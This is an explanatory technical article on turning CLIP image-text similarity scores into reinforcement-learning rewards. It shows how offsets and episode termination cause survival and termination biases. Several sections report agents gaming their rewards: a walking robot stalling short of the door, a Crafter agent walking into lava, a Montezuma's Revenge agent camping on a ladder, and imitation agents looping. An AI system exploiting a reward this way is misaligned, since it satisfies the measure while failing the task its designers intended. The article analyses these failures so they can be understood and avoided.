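# Sign, offset and scale when foundation-model similarity scores become rewards or costs

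## How is an image-text similarity score turned into a reward or a cost?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In a board game, the rules supply the reward. To make a simulated robot kneel, a programmer would have to write a formula that turns joint angles and heights into a score for kneeling, and such formulas are hard to get right. Some researchers therefore compute the reward with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, paired images of a simulated humanoid with the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" and computed the reward from CLIP alone. A human rater watched 100 runs of the trained robot, and in every run it knelt for at least half of the time.

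To turn CLIP's image-text similarity score into a reward or a cost, a designer must decide whether a high score is good or bad for the agent (the sign), what constant to add (the offset), and what to multiply the score by (the scale). If the agent can end a task early, these decisions can change what it learns, even if CLIP ranks every image correctly.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Suppose a two-legged robot must walk across a room to a door and can fall on the way. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At each time step the world is in some state, which here consists of the robot's position, the angles of its joints and how fast it is moving. The agent picks an action, here a set of motor commands, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode is one run from the starting position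 to the end.

After each action the agent receives a reward. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, describe reinforcement learning as a framework for agents that "learn to maximize a scalar reward from experience". A scalar is a single number, so whatever the designer cares about has to fit into one number per step. Some engineers prefer to work with a cost, which the agent minimises. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so a cost of 0.7 is a reward of −0.7.

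Training does not aim at the reward of any single moment. It aims at the return, the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the robot receives 0.25 on each of three steps, its return is 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.2025, or 0.6775. The best policy is the one with the highest return, averaged over the chance events in the robot's world.

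The agent in the kneeling experiment learned from pictures. Rocamonde and colleagues assume that each simulator state produces one fixed picture, so the picture's score serves as the state's score.

### How CLIP scores a picture against a sentence

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, describe the version called ViT-B/32. Its image network divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and turns them into a list of 512 numbers. Its text network turns a sentence into another list of 512 numbers. Such a list is an embedding, and one can think of it as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. The similarity score s is the cosine of the angle between the image's arrow u and the sentence's arrow v:

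s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Dividing by the lengths of the arrows means that only their directions affect the score. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rocamonde and colleagues embed the task sentence once, embed each frame that the agent's actions produce, and use the cosine between the sentence and frame embeddings as the reward.

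CLIP learned its embeddings from 400 million images with captions from the web. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, set out the training objective. From a batch of N images and their N captions one can form N² pairs, of which N belong together. For image i, training raises the fraction

exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and caption j, and τ (tau) is a number that CLIP also learns and that ended at 1/100. A second fraction does the same for each caption against all the images.

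Adding the same constant to every cosine in the batch would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor, leaving the fraction unchanged. The objective therefore depends only on differences between scores, and a score of zero has no special meaning. Because τ is so small, a caption that scores 0.05 higher than another gets e⁵, or about 148, times its weight in the fraction, so CLIP can confidently tell captions apart even when all its scores are close together.

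### Why the scores fill only a narrow band

Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings sit in one narrow cone and its text embeddings in another. They compared 5,000 embeddings from the image transformer with one another, then did the same for the text transformer. The cosines averaged 0.47 for images and 0.51 for text, and none were negative, whereas random directions in so many dimensions would have cosines near 0. The cones exist before any training, because the layers of a deep network tend to shrink the angle between any two inputs. Different random starting weights produce different cones, so the image and text embeddings start out apart, and the contrastive objective keeps them apart. The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and in the trained model the centre of the image embeddings is 0.82 from the centre of the text embeddings.

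Each image-text score is thus the cosine of the angle between a vector from one cone and a vector from the other. The scores cluster because the cones are narrow. They would cluster around 0 if the cones were at right angles, and they cluster around a positive value when the angle between the cones is smaller.

For the CLIP versions in common use, most image-text cosines are positive. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, trained an image generator on several rewards at once, including the CLIP cosine. Their mathematics required nonnegative rewards, so they set any negative value to zero, but this had no effect. They attribute this to the separate cones, which make the cosines "concentrate in a narrow positive band". The lowest CLIP score across all their trained models was 0.26, apparently an average over many pictures rather than the score of a single one. On prompts that ask for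 written text in the picture, training partly on the CLIP score raised its average by about 0.05, from 0.271 to 0.320.

Larger samples give similar results. *CLIPScore* reports no negative cosines across four collections of captions, with values from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4. *Modest-Align* (2025) tabulates scores for about 3.5 million images paired with their own captions from four datasets, and these range from 0.05 to 0.50. In COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, 99.5 per cent of about 567,000 pairs score between 0.20 and 0.40.

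Measuring how much of a similarity score reflects the match requires scoring mismatched pairs as well as matching ones. Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) did this in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images*. They generated pictures of roadwork accidents from written injury reports and scored them with ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP version. The 300 pictures paired with their own report averaged 0.243, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The 22,200 pairs of a picture with some other report averaged 0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The mismatched average was therefore nearly three quarters of the matching average, and the two groups overlap heavily. Neece and colleagues attribute the overlap to how similar their material is, since every picture shows roadworks and every report describes an accident there. An agent's frames are likely to be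 even more alike, because they show the same robot in the same room from one step to the next.

Image-text scores usually fall in this positive band, but not always. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) also finds two cones in CLIP's embeddings of COCO images and captions, but reports an average image-text cosine of about zero, which would make many of the raw scores negative. Hessel and colleagues warn that their range applies only to ViT-B/32 and that other versions may have a different one. None of these measurements used frames from a robot's camera or a simulator. Anyone who plans to use the score as a reward should measure it on frames from the task itself, including frames of failure, before relying on its sign.

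In SigLIP and SigLIP 2, Google's successors to CLIP, image and text embeddings still form two separate clusters, according to *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026). But SigLIP computes its score by multiplying the cosine by a learned scale and adding a learned constant, because it treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question (*BiCLIP*, 2026). A reward taken from SigLIP's output will therefore differ in size, and possibly in sign, from one taken from the cosine of its embeddings, even for the same picture and text.

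### From score to reward

Almost every simple way to turn a similarity score into a reward has the form

r = a·s + b

and involves three choices. The sign of a settles whether the agent earns more for pictures that match the sentence better or for pictures that match it worse. The size of a, the scale, settles how far apart the rewards of a good and a bad picture lie. The constant b, the offset, moves all rewards up or down together.

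The table uses five common formulas to turn similarity scores between 0.20 and 0.30 into rewards or costs. The z-score subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. The table assumes an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.025.

| Reward | a | b | Reward at s = 0.20 | Reward at s = 0.30 | Sign | Pays more for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | always positive | better matches |
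| −s | −1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.30 | always negative | worse matches |
| 1 − s | −1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | always positive | worse matches |
| s − 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.70 | always negative | better matches |
| z-score | 40 | −10 | −2 | 2 | negative below the average, positive above it | better matches |

The sign of a reward doesn't determine how it ranks pictures. Both s and s − 1 rank them in the same order, with the same gaps between them, but s is positive throughout the band and s − 1 is negative. Both 1 − s and −s reverse that order and keep the gaps the same size, but 1 − s is positive throughout the band and −s is negative.

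The form 1 − s is usually used as a cost. For vectors of length 1, it equals half the squared distance between them (Liang and colleagues give the formula), so it is a natural measure of how far a picture is from the sentence. An agent that minimises the cost 1 − s maximises the reward s − 1. If a programmer passes 1 − s to software that expects a reward without reversing the sign, the agent will look for the pictures that match worst. Even the best pictures within the band have a cost of 0.70, although a perfect match would in theory have a cost of zero.

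Other published scores are versions of the same formula. Hessel and colleagues' caption metric is 2.5 times the cosine, with negative values set to zero, which spreads the usual range over most of the interval from 0 to 1. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, PickScore, a CLIP model retrained on people's choices between pictures, is about 3.80 times its cosine. Hessel and colleagues note that their rescaling doesn't change the ranking of captions. A caption metric needs only that ranking, but an agent adds up its rewards, and b can affect a sum in ways that it doesn't affect a ranking.

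The z-score is the only one of the five forms whose a and b come from data. A picture gets zero when its similarity score equals the average for the collection used to compute a and b. If the programmer keeps updating that average and the standard deviation as the agent improves, a and b change, so the same picture earns a different reward late in training than early on.

### What happens when an episode ends

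An episode can end by termination or truncation, which look alike in a log file. Termination is part of the task. For example, the robot reaches the door, or it falls and the simulator stops the run, and there is no reward after that. Truncation happens when the episode reaches a time limit. A simulator with a limit of 1,000 steps will stop a robot mid-stride, even though it could have kept walking and collected more rewards. Those rewards are missing from the log, but they should not be counted as zero.

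To treat endings and ordinary steps with the same mathematics, theorists imagine that a terminated episode goes on for ever in an absorbing state, which the agent enters at termination and never leaves. By convention each step there brings a reward of 0. For a robot that falls on its third step the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + 0 + 0 + …

which is simply the sum of the rewards before the end. A truncated episode has no absorbing state, because the robot was still in an ordinary state when the clock stopped it.

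The conversion r = a·s + b does not apply in the absorbing state. Once the episode has terminated, there is no frame to score, so the reward stays at 0 whatever a and b the programmer chose for the earlier steps. Rewards are positive or negative relative to this zero, so a step with reward 0.25 is better than a step in the absorbing state, and one with reward −0.75 is worse.

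## Why does a constant added to every reward matter when episodes can end early?

A constant offset is added at each step only until the episode ends, so its contribution to the return depends on how long the episode lasts. An agent that can shorten or prolong the episode can change that contribution.

### The offset formula

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the designer adds a constant c to the reward at each of them. The return changes by

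c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c

Multiplying this sum by γ moves every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original sum cancels everything except the first c and a final −γᵀc, so the sum equals

c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

The constant c is multiplied by a discounted length, L = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which counts the steps of the episode but gives later ones less weight. With γ = 0.99, L is 1 for a single step, 18.21 for 20 steps and 63.40 for 100 steps. For an episode that never ends, L is 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

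If every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the agent does, adding −1 to every reward lowers every return by about 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the best policy stays the best. If lengths differ, a positive constant adds more to the returns of long episodes than short ones, and a negative constant subtracts more from them. When chance affects the length, the change in a policy's expected return depends on its average discounted episode length.

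In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that moves on a grid and receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If the designer changes the −1 to +1, an offset of 2, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

Much smaller offsets tend to have the same effect. In *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014) subtract 1 − γ from each reward to make an agent explore more. With γ = 0.99, this subtracts 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of −1 over an endless episode but −0.18 over 20 steps. They warn that in episodic tasks the shift encourages agents to finish as fast as possible, so they add a compensating reward at the end.

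The formula also gives the offset at which two plans change places. If plans A and B have returns G_A and G_B before the offset, and discounted lengths L_A and L_B, they are equally good when

c = −(G_A − G_B) / (L_A − L_B)

On one side of this value the agent should choose A, and on the other side B.

### Three plans for one robot

Take the robot that has to walk to a door, let γ be 0.99, and give it three plans.

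- FINISH: the robot walks to the door. Its frames score 0.25 for 20 steps, and then the episode terminates at the goal.
- STALL: the robot walks about in view of the door without ever going through it. Its frames score 0.25 for ever.
- CRASH: the robot throws itself to the floor. It receives one frame with a score of 0.20, and the episode terminates.

The similarity score ranks walking frames above the falling frame, as it should. If the reward is the raw score, r = s, the return is 0.25 × 18.21 = 4.55 for FINISH, 0.25 × 100 = 25 for STALL and 0.20 for CRASH, so the highest return comes from never arriving. With r = s − 1, each walking step gives a reward of −0.75 and the fall gives −0.80. The returns become −13.66 for FINISH, −75 for STALL and −0.80 for CRASH, so the highest return comes from falling over at once.

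The table shows the three returns for these and some intermediate offsets.

| Offset c | FINISH | STALL | CRASH | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.55 | 25 | 0.20 | STALL |
| −0.24 | 0.18 | 1.00 | −0.04 | STALL |
| −0.252 | −0.036 | −0.200 | −0.052 | FINISH |
| −0.26 | −0.18 | −1.00 | −0.06 | CRASH |
| −1 | −13.66 | −75 | −0.80 | CRASH |

The push towards STALL is survival bias, and the push towards CRASH is termination bias. Termination bias arises whenever the remaining rewards add up to less than zero, even if some rewards in the task are positive, because ending the episode always gives zero.

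In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) found this in an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses, and gains 0.1 for each point it recovers. Once it has completed the achievements within its reach, its remaining rewards come mostly from losing and recovering health. The loss comes first and the recovery is discounted more, so together they add up to slightly less than zero. Walking into lava ends the episode with no penalty. The agent did this in 69 per cent of 10,000 test episodes, and its estimate of future return was negative in about 72 per cent of the states just before it entered the lava. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into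 lava and got better at the two hardest achievements.

### Why tuning the offset is not a practical cure

FINISH has the highest return for some offsets, and the formula for equally good plans shows which. FINISH and STALL tie at c = −0.25, where a walking step is worth exactly zero. Below that value walking costs something, and stopping after 20 steps is better than going on for ever. FINISH and CRASH tie at

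c = −(4.55 − 0.20) / (18.21 − 1) ≈ −0.253

Below that value the 20 steps cost so much that falling is cheaper. FINISH is therefore the best plan only if c lies between about −0.253 and −0.250. The width of this window is

(0.25 − 0.20) / (18.21 − 1) ≈ 0.003

The numerator of the fraction is the gap between a walking frame's score and the falling frame's score. The denominator is the extra discounted length of the successful run, so longer tasks have narrower windows.

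A designer who tried offsets in steps of 0.01 could easily miss a window 0.003 wide. The scores vary by much more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.040 across the matched roadwork pictures that Neece and colleagues scored. Even inside the window, FINISH's return is at most about 0.04 higher than the next-best plan's, whereas STALL leads by more than 20 when the offset is zero. A learning algorithm that estimates returns from noisy runs would struggle to detect such a small difference.

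The window also moves when the task changes:

| Change to the example | Offsets at which FINISH is best |
|---|---|
| None | −0.2529 to −0.2500 |
| The walk takes 5 steps | −0.2628 to −0.2500 |
| The walk takes 100 steps | −0.2508 to −0.2500 |
| Every score is 0.01 higher | −0.2629 to −0.2600 |
| γ is 0.9 | −0.2564 to −0.2500 |

A new camera angle or a reworded sentence could easily raise all the scores by 0.01, and the new window would not overlap the old one. To place the offset correctly, the designer would need to know the score of a successful run to within 0.003 before any agent had learned to produce one. Lowering γ to 0.9 roughly doubles the window's width, but it also discounts a goal 20 steps away more heavily.

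The example makes the problem easier by assuming that walking frames score the same all the way to the door. Ideally, a model that recognises progress would give scores that rise along the way, for example evenly from 0.20 at the start to 0.30 at the door. The robot could then walk to the door, stop just short of it and collect 0.30 per step. Going through the door is better than waiting there only if c is below −0.30, but the walk is better than an immediate fall only if c is above about −0.251, so no offset meets both conditions.

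*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that stalled in this way while playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key, after which the game would end. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

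Marklund and colleagues attribute such stalling to rewarding a state because something good usually follows it. They also show that it can happen in a three-state world that never ends, where the agent maximises its average reward per step and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The agent can wait one step before the goal, or collect a large reward at the goal and then spend a long time in a state with no reward. If the designer gives waiting even a twentieth of the goal's reward, and the period without reward is long enough, waiting is the best policy. An agent may therefore stall because the offset is badly chosen, because the reward for being nearly finished is too high, or both.

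### Why a more accurate model does not remove the fault

The rewards s, s − 0.252 and s − 1 rank the robot's frames identically, but the best plan is STALL under s, FINISH under s − 0.252 and CRASH under s − 1. A test that checks only whether the model scores the right picture higher would give the same result for all three.

Suppose a better model scores walking at 0.40 and falling at 0.05, widening the gap sevenfold. With r = s, STALL earns 40 and FINISH 7.28. With r = s − 1, CRASH earns −0.95 and FINISH −10.93. The agent would still maximize its return by stalling under r = s and crashing under r = s − 1. If the fall scores 0.20, FINISH beats CRASH under r = s − 1 only when every walking frame scores above 0.956, far beyond the maximum of 0.50 in *Modest-Align*. Under r = s, no walking score would make FINISH beat STALL, because STALL earns the same reward per frame for longer.

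*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A network called a discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the expert, and a common formula turns this estimate into a reward that is never negative. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. If the discriminator is fully trained, the step from state 1 to state 2 earns about 0.3, the step to the goal earns about 0.48, and the step from state 2 back to state 1, which the expert never takes, earns almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77, while an agent that goes back once and repeats the first step before finishing gets about 1.06. The discriminator scores the backward step correctly, but the agent still gains by taking it because it can then earn the 0.3 again.

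More training data of the usual kind would not determine the offset either, because CLIP's training objective depends only on differences between scores. Knox and colleagues found the same problem in rewards learned from people's choices between two clips of behaviour. If both clips have the same number of steps, and the learning program assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward, an offset adds the same amount to both totals, so the choices contain no information about it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that an arbitrary constant of this kind can determine whether termination is desirable.

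### When the bias helps

Survival bias is useful if the only way to end an episode early is to fail. In a balancing task, a robot that falls loses the rewards it could still have collected, so any positive reward encourages it to stay up. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training legged robots, for example, adds a constant "survival" reward at each step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

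Termination bias is useful if the only way to end an episode early is to succeed. Without the CRASH plan, s − 1 would be a good reward for the walking robot, because FINISH earns −13.66 and STALL earns −75. A robot that reached the door in 15 steps rather than 20 would earn −10.50. Designers commonly use this kind of per-step penalty when they want a task done quickly.

The robot in the example, like many real robots, can end its episode by succeeding or by failing. A positive reward then discourages both endings, and a negative one encourages both.

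When a task suits the reward's bias, good results are weak evidence that the similarity score is informative. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that give the same reward at every step. If that reward is positive, the agent's goal is to prolong the episode as much as possible, and if it is negative, to end it as soon as possible. A robot could therefore learn to balance from a positive score that didn't depend on the image. Kostrikov and colleagues raise the same objection in imitation learning, where an algorithm with a strictly positive reward can often solve such tasks regardless of how the discriminator classifies the agent's actions.

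### How large a success bonus would have to be

A designer can also leave the offset alone and pay a bonus when the robot reaches the door. With r = s, the bonus has to make up for everything the robot would have earned by stalling from then on. If the robot receives the bonus together with its last reward, the bonus must exceed

0.25 × γ / (1 − γ) = 24.75

This is 99 times the reward for a step. With γ = 0.999 the bonus would have to exceed 249.75.

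With r = s − 1, the walk's return before the bonus is 12.86 lower than that of an immediate fall, and the bonus has to more than make up the difference. It arrives at the twentieth step, where discounting reduces it to about 83 per cent of its full value, so it must exceed 15.6. If the door were 100 steps away, the bonus would have to exceed 126. If the robot reached the door on only half of its 20-step attempts, and the failed attempts accumulated the same penalties, the bonus would have to be about 31.

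Under s − 1, a penalty for falling can serve the same purpose, but in this example it would have to exceed 12.86. In Crafter, a penalty of 2 was enough because the agent expected to lose very little by staying alive. Under r = s, a penalty for falling would not help, because the robot already prefers to stay up but never finishes. Both the bonus and the penalty also require a way to detect success or failure other than the similarity score. Another solution is to keep counting the score after the episode ends.

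### Where the agent cannot choose the length

Adding a constant to every reward does no harm if the agent cannot affect how many rewards it receives. For example, an image generator may receive one score for each finished image. Adding −1 to scores of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30 gives −0.76, −0.73 and −0.70. The third image is still the best by the same margin, and the generator cannot avoid the negative rewards by stopping early.

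Some training methods explicitly remove the constant. *MIRL* (2026) describes one for models that answer questions about images. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each complete answer receives one reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An offset raises every reward and the average by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. Differences in answer length don't matter because each answer is rewarded only once, but they would matter if the designer gave the reward for every word.

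An offset also has no effect on an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate score, because the agent doesn't add up rewards over multiple steps.

Designers can also fix the length of an episode by letting it run to a time limit even after the robot has fallen or reached the door. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers who learn rewards from human choices often do this partly because their methods perform badly when lengths vary. But ending episodes early can help. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), ending the episode when any part of a simulated humanoid except its feet touched the ground made walking easier to learn, because it removed many local optima, which are mediocre solutions that no small change improves.

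In a continuing task, which never terminates, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, where γ is the discount factor, so the best policy stays the same. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) note that a common offset can be added only in such tasks, because in episodic ones "it changes the underlying problem". Even in continuing tasks, all five widely used learning algorithms they tested performed poorly when the rewards shared a large offset. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward made the algorithms insensitive to the offset.

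## What do experiments show about agents that follow the sign of the reward?

The clearest way to separate the effect of a reward's sign from that of its content is to replace the reward with a constant of the same sign and see what the agent still learns. Researchers have run such tests mainly in imitation learning that computes the reward from D, a discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, as in the earlier three-state example. In the adversarial form, the discriminator keeps training alongside the agent.

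### Three formulas and a constant

Kostrikov and colleagues compared three formulas for that reward, written here with natural logarithms.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | mixed |

All three rewards are higher for actions that look more like the expert's, but their curves differ in shape as well as offset. −ln(1 − D) rises fastest between good and very good actions, and ln D rises fastest between very bad and bad ones. Comparing the three with a trained discriminator therefore mixes the effect of the sign with the effect of the shape. Fixing D at 0.5 removes the effect of the shape because each reward becomes a constant, which is 0.69 for −ln(1 − D), −0.69 for ln D and 0 for the third.

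Kostrikov and colleagues ran this control on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They used no demonstrations and an untrained discriminator that always gave 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for every step before a fall. From this constant reward, the agent learned a good deal about staying up. It scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network directly on the expert's actions.

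The same positive formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. In two tasks, a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block against another. The agent failed completely to copy the demonstrated behaviour, even though it had 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and its discriminator trained normally.

### Why looping beats finishing

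Kostrikov and colleagues explain such failures with the three-state example, in which an agent earns more reward by turning back once before it finishes. Their rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48 are base-10 logarithms, but machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms, so the figures need to be recalculated.

The best possible discriminator sets D to the expert's share of an action divided by the sum of the expert's and the agent's shares. The step from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D is 0 there. With −ln(1 − D) the three rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. For γ = 0.99 the returns are

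expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

agent: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The detour still has the higher return because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every reward by 2.303, and multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the returns. Going straight to the goal is better only if the first step's reward is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the goal step's reward. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 0.02, and the actual ratio of the two rewards is 0.63. The discount factor would have to fall below about 0.73 for the direct route to be better.

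With either of the other two formulas, a perfect discriminator would give the backward step an infinitely negative reward, which rules out the detour. *DERAIL* (2020) later turned the example into two small diagnostic tasks, one with a reward of +1 per step and one with −1.

### A learned reward for the absorbing state

All of these agents received a reward of zero after termination, regardless of the expert's episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning that reward too. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds one entry to the list of numbers that describes each state. This entry is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for every other state. The absorbing state's other entries are all 0. DAC appends the absorbing state to every terminated episode, both the expert's and the agent's, so that the discriminator can score it.

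If the expert always reaches a goal and the agent never does, the absorbing state appears only in the expert's data, so D is high there and ending the episode earns a high reward. If the expert never falls and the agent often does, D is low in that state and falling earns a low reward. On the Kuka tasks, DAC quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

There is a shortcut. An agent that stays in the absorbing state for ever collects the same reward r_abs at every step, so one can add the whole sum to the last ordinary reward r_T:

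R_T = r_T + γ r_abs / (1 − γ)

Kostrikov and colleagues found this version much less stable than letting the agent learn the absorbing state's value step by step. They don't say why, but a likely cause is the multiplier, which is 99 when γ = 0.99. If D for the absorbing state drifts from 0.50 to 0.55 during training, the mixed reward rises from 0 to 0.20, and the return for ending an episode jumps by about 20. An agent that learns the value gradually averages over many such drifts.

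The best evidence that the treatment of endings caused the differences between formulas comes from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), in which Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with randomly varied settings. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ended early if a robot fell or dropped a pen, so longer episodes went with better behaviour. On these tasks, the positive formula, −ln(1 − D), did much better than the others without the absorbing state, but adding that state removed the advantage. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the formula's success had come from its bias and not from imitation. With the absorbing state, the mixed formula did best wherever a trained agent had supplied the demonstrations, and ln D came close behind.

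### When success and failure both end the episode

In Hopper, an episode ends early only when the agent fails, and on the Kuka arm the ending that matters is a success. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested agents that could end an episode by failing or by succeeding, as the door-seeking robot can.

They first work out when survival bias should appear. Suppose an ideal discriminator pays R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can take R and finish, or it can alternate wrong and right steps for ever and collect

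γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

This exceeds R once γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is nearly 50R.

The experiments used MiniGrid, a set of simple tasks on small grids. Two of the five tasks, Empty and DoorKey, end early only when the agent reaches the goal, which in DoorKey lies behind a locked door. The others also have a wrong way to finish:

- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts.
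- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode in either case.
- In DistShift, the agent crosses a room beside lava, and touching the lava or the goal ends the episode.

Each imitating agent learned from 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. Jena and colleagues trained every method three times and tested each resulting policy on 20 episodes. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

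| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| constant 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents given the positive reward formula showed almost total survival bias, running to the time limit in every task. Rewards from a trained discriminator worked hardly better than a constant reward.

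With a constant negative reward and no demonstrations, the agent solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor the agent went to the nearest door, which is red one time in four. Jena and colleagues give its success rate as 25 per cent in their discussion, but their table gives 38 per cent. In RedBlueDoors the agent never succeeded, as expected of an agent that heads straight for the blue door.

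Training the discriminator overcame much of the termination bias, and agents rewarded with ln D succeeded in 83 to 93 per cent of episodes on the three tasks with a wrong ending. The lack of a lower limit on ln D probably helped. An action with D = 0.001 gets a reward of −6.9, about the same as ten steps at D = 0.5, and a whole expert run lasted only about ten steps. A wrong ending could therefore bring a larger penalty than the whole walk to the right one.

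DAC did worse than plain ln D on those same three tasks. Jena and colleagues blame its single absorbing state, which the agent enters whether it opens the red door or a wrong one. The agent then collects the same rewards in both cases, and these can outweigh the penalty for the last wrong action. DAC's 26 per cent in GoToDoor is about what an agent would score by opening doors at random. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of DAC with a different learning algorithm, which weakens the comparison, but their objection holds for any task in which success and failure lead to the same absorbing state.

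### Are rewards of mixed sign unbiased?

Jena and colleagues call ln D − ln(1 − D) a "neutral" reward and argue that it overcomes both biases. With their ideal discriminator, the reward is R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent that loops before the goal then gets −R + γR − γ²R + …, or −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than the R it would get for finishing. An agent that ends the episode early with a wrong action gets −R at the last step, which is also less than R.

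The argument assumes that the agent can already collect R by acting as the expert does. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so D is below 0.5 and the mixed reward is negative for nearly everything the agent does. They report that agents commonly learned to end episodes early to avoid further penalties.

The robot from the earlier example shows how this happens. Suppose the discriminator gives the robot's clumsy walking D = 0.3 and its fall D = 0.05. Each walking step then earns −0.85 and the fall earns −2.94. Twenty steps to the door return −15.4, so falling at once gives a higher return, even though the discriminator rates the fall as much less expert-like. If the robot walked well enough to get D = 0.6, each step would earn 0.41 and the walk would return 7.4, but a robot that has learned to fall at once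 gets little practice at walking.

MiniGrid was a mild test of this problem. The tasks take about ten steps, the expert data were plentiful, and a good agent finishes quickly in all five tasks, so a reward that tends to be negative partly encourages the right behavior. None of the tasks rewarded staying alive, and Kostrikov and colleagues saw the mixed formula fail on tasks that do. The margin over ln D was also small, about two to seven of the 60 test episodes per task.

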